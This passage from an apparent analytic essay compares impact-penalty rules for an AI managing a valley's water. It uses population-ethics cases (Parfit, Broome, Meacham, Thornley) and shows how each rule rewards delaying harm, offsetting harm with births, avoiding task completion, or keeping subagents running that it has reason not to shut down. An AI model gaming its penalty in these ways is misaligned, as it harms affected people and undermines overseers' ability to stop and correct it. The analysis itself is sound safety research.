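| 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 40 | 67% |
| 80 | 18% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 160 | less than 0.1% |

These assumptions are invented, and a small action in a remote place might take longer to affect births elsewhere. But under any similar model, the AI has a reason to postpone harm. Suppose it builds a cheap dam that will eventually burst and cost each of 1,000 people downstream one unit of welfare. The penalty is about 670 if the dam bursts after 40 years and about 45 if it bursts after 100. The AI would prefer the later flood even if ten times as many people lived downstream by then, since the penalty would be only about 450.

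The shared-only penalty gives almost no protection to people living more than a few centuries from now. Pummer describes a carbon policy that would be slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive today and much better for trillions of different people from two centuries onwards. If an AI ended such a policy, the people alive now would gain slightly and the shared-only penalty would be close to 0, or exactly 0 if everyone who existed in both worlds gained. The penalty would be enormous under the other three rules.

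Resetting the baseline at each action helps only partly. The penalty again covers the people alive at that moment, but over the following centuries it still eventually covers no one.

A penalty that applies only when the AI finishes its task gives it another reason to delay. Alamdari and colleagues point out that an AI may avoid finishing to put off a bad final score. They prove that this won't happen if every step lowers the AI's total reward, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and the AI can always find a way to finish. If the final score covered only shared agents who were still alive, an AI that caused lasting damage would also gain by waiting for them to die. A small loss at each step might not outweigh that gain.

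### The case for the rule

The same indifference has advantages. It avoids the apparent duty under total utilitarianism to have as many children as possible, which Arrhenius describes in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*. Under the shared-only rule, each newcomer and each absent agent adds 0 to the penalty, so the AI can't make up for Ben's lost land by arranging happy births, and it has no reason to prevent births merely because some of the children would be unhappy. It may still interfere with births to avoid a penalty for harming someone, as in the canal example.

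*The Value of a Person* states a similar idea, the "constituency principle". It applies when two states of affairs contain the same people, except that one also contains an extra person with a good life. The principle ranks the two states solely by how good they are for the people they have in common. This is a natural way to express the thought that adding a person is neutral. The principle is much more limited than the shared-only rule, because it doesn't cover Dee, who takes someone else's place, or Flo, whose life is bad.

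Even within its limits, the principle runs into difficulty if we could add Eli to the valley at 1 or at 6 without affecting anyone else. It implies that either addition would leave things exactly as good as before, so the two must be equally good, although 6 is clearly better for Eli. The penalty has the same problem in the case of Dee's missing filter.

The rule also has the advantage of needing less information about welfare. It compares Ben's life in one world with his life in the other, and doesn't require judging whether Dee's life is better than Cal's. Adding up the losses assumes that one unit means the same for everyone, but it doesn't require a zero point. If we added 100 to both of Ben's figures, his loss would still be 1. The zero-for-absent rule and the repair for Flo both depend on where zero is, and so does the totals rule when the number of people changes.

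The shared-only penalty also lets the AI act, because it is 0 for changes in who is born. Even a small action may change a great many births, and under the zero-for-absent rule each missing person could count as a large loss.

For a robot that cooks one meal in a shared kitchen, these advantages are probably reason enough to use the rule, because everyone it is likely to affect exists in both worlds. They are much less persuasive for an AI that runs a valley's water supply for decades. The rule's neutrality about how many people exist is attractive, but to get it the designer has to accept a penalty that ignores how well most of them live.

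### Agents that can be copied or split

The shared-only rule requires us to tell whether someone in the action world is the same individual as someone in the baseline. The forum post *Person-moment affecting views* questions whether we can, even for ordinary people. If no deep fact settles whether two stages of a life belong to the same person, then "person" is a convenient label for a cluster of moments. In the post's example, Alice is a computer scientist in one world and a dissatisfied fighter pilot in another. If we counted each moment of her life as a separate individual, no moment after the worlds diverged would exist in both, and the penalty would be 0 whatever the AI did to her. To avoid this, a designer has to choose how to group moments into individuals, and that choice determines whom the penalty protects.

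The everyday grouping works well enough for people but is harder to apply to software, and AI systems now regularly start and direct other AI agents. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, mention dozens of Claude agents that worked together to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. They studied how five models treat other model instances in seven settings. In one setting, a model sends a subagent to write code, and a reviewer then insults the subagent. In another, a model is asked to design experiments on other models, some of which give their subjects rigged or impossible tasks.

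Claude Opus 4.8 behaved in ways that looked considerate 38% of the time across all settings, compared with 27–32% for the other models. When Claude designed experiments with impossible tasks, it gave the subject a way to leave in 29% of cases without being asked. Cassel and colleagues can't say whether concern for the other model caused any of this. Whether AI models have welfare is uncertain and contested.

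If a designer did put AI agents on the penalty's list, the shared-only rule would treat every newly started subagent as a newcomer. The AI could give the worst work to fresh instances, or use them as experimental subjects, without incurring a penalty. With a stepwise baseline, an instance would gain protection once it was running, so ending it early could count as a loss. Since the penalty would then discourage stopping agents but not starting them, the AI could end up with a growing number that it had a reason not to shut down. That would also be a safety problem, because shutdown is a standard oversight tool, one of several that Cassel and colleagues list as possible harms to a model's welfare.

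Names are an unreliable way to track these agents. In one of the study's settings, Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 51% of the time when it was labeled "Opus 4.8", and to Opus 4.8 15% of the time when it was labeled "GPT-5.5". The label made a significant difference, but the actual model did not. A penalty that identified agents by label would let an AI turn a shared agent into a newcomer by renaming it.

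Copying raises a deeper problem because someone can duplicate a running program so that two instances continue from the same point, each with an equal claim to be the original. Thornley adapts a human version of this case from Parfit. Surgeons could divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body, creating Lefty and Righty, who would both have her memories and character. The figures give welfare before and after the operation.

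| Outcome | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Split | 80 | – | – |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

Thornley asks which of Lefty and Righty a person-affecting view should treat as extra, meaning that their welfare doesn't count in the usual way. If both are extra, only Anna's figure matters and No Split is better than Split A, by 80 to 70. But Split A seems better for Anna. If only Lefty survived the operation, Anna would have a wonderful life ahead, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could make that worse. Forbidding the split therefore seems to rule out what is best for the only person the view was meant to protect. Treating only Lefty or only Righty as extra would be arbitrary, because the two could be alike in every relevant way.

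Perhaps Lefty and Righty should each count for half. Thornley tests this with Split B and Split C. Split B seems better for Anna than No Split, because Lefty's 90 brings her to 100 even without Righty. Split C seems better still, since it is more equal and has a higher total, so it should also be better for Anna than No Split. But with half weights, Split C scores only 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, less than No Split's 80.

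The remaining answer is that neither person who results from a split is extra, so both count in full. The view then faces versions of the problems that person-affecting views were supposed to avoid. If we add up the welfare of everyone who results from a split, we ought to divide people with wonderful lives into huge numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living. We might also have to create happy new copies of one person instead of relieving another person's suffering.

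The next table converts these answers into shared-only penalties, with No Split as the baseline. The last row adds a case in which the AI lowers Anna to 10 and then splits her into 70 people at 1 each.

| Plan | Copies are newcomers | Copies count for half | Copies count in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Split C | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Anna at 10, then 70 copies at 1 | 70 | 35 | 0 |

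If the penalty treats copies as newcomers, the AI can harm them without being penalized. If it counts them in full, the AI can ruin Anna's life and offset the loss by making enough copies of her.

One could reply to Thornley that the trouble comes from adding up the copies' welfare, not from the person-affecting view, but averaging their welfare instead seems to go wrong too. Suppose that by default only Lefty will exist, at −100, and that we could add Righty at −10 by lowering Lefty to −180. The average rises from −100 to −95, so the change counts as an improvement, although it seems plainly worse for Anna. Other ways of combining welfare may do better, but Thornley points out that a total utilitarian could adopt them too, so they give no reason to prefer a person-affecting view.

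Another reply holds that Lefty and Righty both existed all along, sharing one body until the operation. Suppose Anna will live at −100 if left whole, and each half will live at −99 if she is split immediately. On this account, two people each gain 1, and a shared-only penalty would be 0. On a more natural reading, the split nearly doubles the suffering.

The most promising reply is that splitting people is less objectionable than creating strangers, because the original person benefits. Thornley answers that each of the resulting people in the crowded world is connected to someone who could have had a wonderful life, which seems to make their mediocre lives harder to accept. Thornley admits to having no further arguments about sacrifices that the present generation might make for its own distant copies, and says only that the benefit to the original people makes little difference. A defender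 of person-affecting views can reasonably disagree, since these views are about benefits to particular people. But that defence requires copies to count in full, and a penalty that counts them this way lets the AI offset harm to Anna by making copies of her.

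## What a penalty that compares different people rewards

If a penalty counts copies in full, an AI can offset harm to Anna by making more copies of her. Under some of the rules that compare different people, ordinary births can also offset that harm. The totals, pairing and zero-for-absent rules all favour the canal over the dam, but each creates its own incentives. The penalties below are new calculations, not figures from the works discussed.

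### Making up for harm with a new life

Suppose the AI builds the dam and also arranges for one more child, Eve, to be born in the valley with a welfare of 8.

| Agent | Baseline | Dam | Dam with Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ben | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Cal | 8 | – | – |
| Dee | – | 3 | 3 |
| Eve | – | – | 8 |
| Total | 24 | 18 | 26 |

Eve's birth doesn't make Ben or Dee better off, yet it lowers the penalty from 6 to 0 under the totals rule and from 6 to 1 under the pairing rule. The penalty stays at 9 under the zero-for-absent rule, which treats Eve's life as a gain from 0 to 8 and does not count gains.

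The two falls have different causes. The totals rule caps the sum:

**max(0, Σ baseline welfare − Σ action-world welfare)**

Eve's 8 goes into the second sum before the cap applies, so it cancels the losses elsewhere. The pairing rule caps each comparison separately and then adds up the results:

**Σ max(0, baseline welfare − action-world welfare)**

Here nobody's gain can cancel Ben's loss of 1. The other 5 disappears because the rule uses the matching with the smallest loss, which now pairs Cal with Eve. Dee is left unpaired, and she isn't counted because her life is worth living. If Dee had to stay paired with Cal, the penalty would still be 6.

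Meacham's own method also picks the harmless match when one outcome has a person at 10 and the other has people at 10 and 5. That seems right when the person at 5 is simply added. In the valley, Dee is born because Cal is not, and the pairing rule no longer reflects this once a better match is available.

Meacham accepts that one could add further matching conditions before the one that minimises harm. A designer could first pair children who have the same parents, which would keep Dee paired with Cal and the penalty at 6. This works for about one generation. Dee's children will belong to a family that doesn't exist in the baseline, so the rule would have to match them by welfare again.

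The decreases-only formula from Alamdari and colleagues can cap in either way, depending on whether each value function covers one agent or several. They note that even this formula may reward an AI for causing harm and then doing "just enough good" to balance it. If a single function covers everyone's total welfare, just enough good in the dam case is 6. One child at 6 or six children at 1 would provide that, so the AI would choose whichever was easier to arrange. The pairing rule is stricter here, because with six children at 1, Dee would still be the best match for Cal and the penalty would still be 6.

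Once the total is back to 24, the totals rule gives no further reward for births. With an inaction baseline, though, any surplus carries over. Dam with Eve leaves a surplus of 2, so the AI could later take another 2 from Ben without penalty. A stepwise baseline prevents this, but the AI could still avoid the penalty by combining the damage and the birth in one action.

Births can also offset harm to people already alive. In one of Parfit's cases, either Tom lives to 80, or Tom lives to 40 and so does Dick, who would otherwise never exist. If each year of life counts as one unit, the totals rule gives the second outcome no penalty, because Dick's forty years offset the forty Tom loses. The pairing rule gives it a penalty of 40. Parfit also thinks the second outcome is worse, but his reason is that the same sum of benefits is better when fewer people share it, not that Tom's loss matters more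 than Dick's benefit. So even someone who accepts wide principles can reject the totals rule in this case.

The same issue arises in the ethics of killing animals. *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (McMahan, 2025) examines Peter Singer's view that creating a new animal can offset killing one that lacks self-consciousness, but that persons are not replaceable in this way. McMahan finds much of Singer's support for this exception untenable. The totals rule has no exception for persons, so a designer who wants one has to add it.

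It might seem enough to declare that births are neutral, so that they can't count in an AI's favour. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, shows why this is harder than it sounds. The figures here are invented to illustrate his argument:

| Outcome | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | – |
| B | 8 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 7 |

If adding the woman is neutral, B is not worse than A. C is better than B, since the woman gains much more than the man loses and the two end up equal. So C is not worse than A either. But C differs from A only by a harm to the man and a supposedly neutral addition, so the addition has cancelled the harm. Broome calls neutrality that can cancel a harm in this way "greedy".

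A penalty that caps person by person avoids the problem because it always counts the man's loss. If the man already exists, moving from A to C carries a penalty of 1 under the shared-only, pairing and zero-for-absent rules. But moving from B to C, which almost everyone would welcome, also carries a penalty of 1.

### Pressure for and against births

Now suppose the AI pipes water in from the next valley. Ann and Ben stay at 8, but the construction disrupts the couple's plans and they never have a child. The shared-only penalty for this outcome, No birth, is 0 because neither shared agent loses anything. The pairing penalty is also 0 because that rule counts shortfalls only for people who exist in the action world. The penalty is 8 under the totals rule, because total welfare falls from 24 to 16, and 8 under the zero-for-absent rule, because Cal is counted as dropping from 8 to 0.

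The pairing rule therefore gives the AI a reason to prevent some births. If the AI digs the canal and Cal is born at 6, the penalty is 3. If it also prevents the birth, the penalty is 1, because a child who is never born can't fall short of anyone. Replacing Cal with a different child at 6 wouldn't lower the penalty, because that child would still fall 2 short of Cal. On a large enough scale, this becomes the objection that Meacham's theory can require an empty future.

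A designer could remove this incentive by also counting the baseline welfare, if above 0, of every absent agent left without a pair. The penalty would then be 8 for No birth and 9 for the canal without a child. It would stay at 6 for Dam and 1 for Dam with Eve, because someone in each of those worlds pairs with Cal.

This penalty gives the AI a reason to cause births rather than prevent them. Starting from No birth, the AI could lower its penalty from 8 to 7 by causing a child to be born at 1, or to 0 with a child at 8. If the couple decided against a child after the works began, the AI could lower its penalty by persuading them to have one. Most people would find this objectionable even if the child would be happy.

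Because the rule counts only the best match, it would also give the AI some incentive to cause extra births. Suppose any child born after the AI acts has an equal chance of living at 3 or at 8, independently of the others. With one child, the expected shortfall against Cal's 8 is 2.5. With two children it is 1.25, because there is a shortfall only if both live at 3. With three it is about 0.6, and each further birth would lower the expected penalty again.

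Pairing people by their expected welfare would prevent this. Each child would then count as 5.5, and the shortfall would be 2.5 however many children there were. Meacham mentions expected welfare as one natural way to handle uncertainty when he answers the worry that his view forbids having children because any child might turn out miserable. For example, a child with a 95% chance of living at 8 and a 5% chance of living at −10 has an expected welfare of 7.1, so the birth would do no expected harm.

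Meacham's view still counts against a birth if the child's expected welfare is below 0. He imagines a deity who can add two people to a happy world, one extremely happy and the other with a life just below worth living. On his view, the deity should not add them. Meacham says that once he sets aside distractions such as the survival of the species, he no longer finds this verdict wrong. Someone who does find it wrong will also object to the pairing penalty, which penalizes the second person's misery but gives no credit for the first person's happiness.

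The totals rule gives an AI the most general incentive to cause births. As Singer notes in *Taking Life* (2011), anyone who thinks it good to create happy life should presumably want the planet to hold as many happy beings as it can. The cap stops the rule from going that far, because an AI gains nothing by raising the total above the baseline. But an AI that does a lot of damage would still have reason to cause many births to make up for it.

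It could do so with only a few births. Broome points out that a small change in population is likely to persist, because a few extra people now mean some extra people in every later generation. Suppose the AI causes one extra birth in the valley, followed by one extra person in each of the next nine generations, each with a welfare of 8. Total welfare rises by 80, which is five times Ann and Ben's combined welfare.

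Broome's main example is climate change. He expected it to kill tens of millions of people and to change how many people ever live, though he would not predict whether that number would rise or fall. The change in numbers could well outweigh the deaths. An AI using the totals rule might therefore get no penalty for a policy that killed millions if the later population was larger.

Broome concludes that there can be at most one level of welfare at which adding a person is neutral. If that level is 5, we can adapt the totals rule by counting each person's welfare minus 5. The penalties for Dam with Eve and No birth are then both 3, so the rule gives the AI less incentive to bring about births like Eve's. But it also counts Dee's life, which has a welfare of 3, as a loss of 2. The AI could build the dam and lower its penalty from 6 to 4 by preventing Dee's birth, even though her life would be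 worth living.

### A penalty for replacing everyone

The zero-for-absent rule gives no credit for new lives, so the AI can't use Eve to make up for anything. But the rule treats replacing one happy child with another as if someone had lost an entire life. If Dee lived at 20, the penalty for the dam would still be 9. The rule also penalizes replacing Cal with a different child at 8 more than lowering Cal from 8 to 1, since the first has a penalty of 8 and the second a penalty of 7.

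Over time, actions change who exists on a huge scale. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) estimates that an action has probably changed a conception once it has altered, even slightly, the timing of events on 700,000 days of people's lives. A single drive to the supermarket may not change a conception, but it carries a real risk of doing so.

Suppose a trivial action eventually replaces a billion future people with a billion different people, and everyone in both groups has a welfare level of 8. Nobody alive loses anything, and the future goes equally well.

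| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Shared-only | 0 |
| Totals | 0 |
| Pairing | 0 |
| Zero-for-absent | 8 billion |

If the task reward is 5, the AI acts only if β is below about 0.0000000006. At that weight, taking everything from Ann and Ben would reduce the AI's reward by a hundred-millionth of a unit. This is an extreme form of the problem that Lindner and colleagues describe for chaotic systems.

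MacAskill and Mogensen describe a similar problem in human ethics. Many people believe that reasons against harming someone are stronger than reasons to benefit someone. But an ordinary car trip will eventually lead to deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and will prevent about as many others. If the harms count for more, it seems we should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen compare ordinary action to being paid a dollar to roll enchanted dice that will either kill a stranger or save one. Most people who give extra weight to harm would refuse to roll.

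A penalty that ignores all gains is an extreme version of this view. The problem affects every rule that caps losses person by person, including the zero-for-absent rule. Suppose an AI's errand changes which living people later die in road accidents, so that 100 people lose 4 units of welfare each and another 100 gain 4 each. The penalty is 400 under the shared-only and pairing rules and 0 under the totals rule. If the accidents instead happen to people not yet born, the pairing penalty is also 0, because the rule can match people with equal welfare.

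MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that this problem fades fast enough as shared agents become scarce, because they expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone an action affects also owes their existence to it. Their solution is to accept a demanding duty to improve the long-run future, so that foreseeable benefits outweigh unforeseeable harms. An AI with a capped penalty can't use this solution unless its task reward covers such benefits.

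They are also unsure whether staying still always counts as merely allowing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until they suffocate, you seem to have killed them. An inaction baseline removes this doubt by defining the penalty for doing nothing as 0, which makes inaction even more attractive to an AI than to a person who accepts the paralysis argument.

An AI that does act can still lower its zero-for-absent penalty by controlling who is born. It might store embryos, or steer couples back to their exact baseline timing so that Cal is conceived on schedule. This is a form of offsetting, like putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. If Cal is never born anyway, the penalty gives the AI little reason to look after whoever is born instead. With an inaction baseline, lowering Dee from 3 to 1 adds nothing to the penalty, because she still has more than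 0.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) studied a related incentive to interfere with events. They reward an AI for staying able to complete possible future tasks, which can lead it to stop other agents from doing anything irreversible. To prevent that, they leave out any task that would not have been achievable by default, for example if the AI had done nothing. They prove that this filter works in worlds where nothing is random. A similar filter would not help with births, because Cal exists by default and so would not be filtered out.

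Comparing expected welfare before the action helps more, because a trivial action that leaves every possible child's chances unchanged then carries no penalty. But if the dam replaces one set of possible children with another, its penalty is still 8 plus Ben's 1, however well the new children would live.

Expected welfare can hide harm to people who already exist, as it did with Treatment 2. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a case from Frances Kamm in which a town considers buying an ambulance with an onboard AI. The AI will run over a pedestrian if stopping would cause a greater number of patients on board to die. If everyone in the town is safer on average with this ambulance, an expected-welfare penalty would be 0, but most people would say that it is wrong for the town to use it.

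### What wide rules add

Parfit's energy example shows the case for a wide rule most clearly. Suppose an AI that runs a power grid chooses a cheap policy that harms nobody now alive. In the baseline, a billion people born in later centuries would each have a welfare level of 8. The table compares three possible results of the cheap policy, in each of which a billion different people are born instead.

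| Welfare under the cheap policy | Shared-only | Totals | Pairing | Zero-for-absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 5 billion | 5 billion | 8 billion |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 billion |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 billion |

Only the totals and pairing rules distinguish the bad future from the other two. The shared-only rule assigns no penalty to any of the three, and the zero-for-absent rule penalizes them equally. Nobody in the bad future is worse off than they would have been, but a penalty that can't distinguish that future from the others fails to measure most of what an AI with long-term influence could do.

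This case doesn't depend on how we count extra births, because the population is the same size throughout. The problems with Eve and No birth all came from comparing worlds with different population sizes. When the sizes match, the pairing and totals rules mostly agree, and both give the answer most people would give about Cal and Dee.

The totals penalty and the pairing penalty do differ over inequality. If half of the billion people lived at 13 and half at 3, total welfare would be unchanged and the totals penalty would be 0. The pairing penalty would be 2.5 billion, since half a billion people would fall 5 short of their pairs. The pairing rule would give the same penalty for the opposite move, from that unequal future to one where everybody lived at 8, so it protects the baseline's distribution, whether or not that helps the worse off.

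### Giving shared agents more weight

A designer might want a penalty that registers Dee's hard life but still treats Ben's loss as more serious. One such design, a version of the two-tier view, matches shared agents with themselves and counts their losses in full. It then pairs the remaining newcomers with absent agents and multiplies their shortfalls by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The penalties are:

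- **Dam:** 1 + 5*w*, for Ben and for Dee against Cal
- **Canal:** 1 + 2 = 3, for Ben and for Cal, who is a shared agent here

The two penalties are equal when *w* is 0.4. Below that weight, the dam has the smaller penalty, so the AI still gains by replacing Cal, and above it the canal has the smaller penalty. The weight at which the AI switches to the canal also depends on the task reward. If β is 1 and the canal earns 1 less than the dam, the AI chooses the canal only if *w* is above 0.6.

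A weight of 0.5 works when the rewards are equal, but only because Dee's life is so much harder than Cal's. If Dee's welfare is *x*, the dam has the larger penalty only when *w* is above 2/(8 − *x*).

| Dee's welfare | Weight at which Dam and Canal tie |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 5.5 | 0.8 |

As Dee's welfare approaches the 6 that Cal would have with the canal, the threshold approaches 1. So for any weight below 1, the AI in some cases does better by replacing a child with someone worse off than by harming the original child.

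Low weights also fail when the baseline resets after every action. In the circle of three outcomes described earlier, each outcome has one person at 10 and another at 5. Going directly from the first outcome to the third carries a penalty of 5, because someone who exists in both outcomes loses 5. Going through the second carries two penalties of 5*w*, so the detour has the lower total penalty whenever *w* is below 0.5.

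The penalty can avoid the first problem by giving full weight to people already alive when the AI acts and a lower weight to everyone born later. Cal and Dee then have the same weight, so the penalty is 1 + 5*w* for the dam and 1 + 2*w* for the canal. The canal has the smaller penalty at any weight above 0. The drawback is that harming Cal before birth now adds less to the penalty. At a weight of 0.4, taking 2 units from Cal adds 0.8, which is less than the 1 for Ben's land. Parfit's warning about generations that each favour themselves also applies here.

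The caring coefficients of Alamdari and colleagues could serve as these weights. But they point out that agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that a designer might also need the coefficients to correct for this. A coefficient of 0.4 for future children could then mean that they matter less, that their welfare is measured on a scale with larger numbers, or both. Putting everyone's welfare on one scale before choosing the weights would be clearer.

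None of these weights stops the AI from using Eve to make up for Dee's hard life. The mixed penalty for Dam with Eve is 1 whatever *w* is, because Eve pairs with Cal, which leaves no shortfall to weight. To stop this, the designer also has to change the matching, for example by pairing within families.

### The rules compared

All four plans in the table are assumed to supply the valley with water and earn the same task reward, so the AI chooses the one with the smallest penalty. "Absent counted" means the penalty includes the welfare of absent agents who have no pair.

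| Rule | Dam | Canal | Dam with Eve | No birth | AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-only | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No birth |
| Mixed, newcomers' weight 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No birth |
| Pairing | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No birth |
| Pairing, absent counted | 6 | 3 | 1 | 8 | Dam with Eve |
| Pairing within families, absent counted | 6 | 3 | 6 | 8 | Canal |
| Totals | 6 | 3 | 0 | 8 | Dam with Eve |
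| Totals, neutral level 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | any except Dam |
| Zero-for-absent | 9 | 3 | 9 | 8 | Canal |
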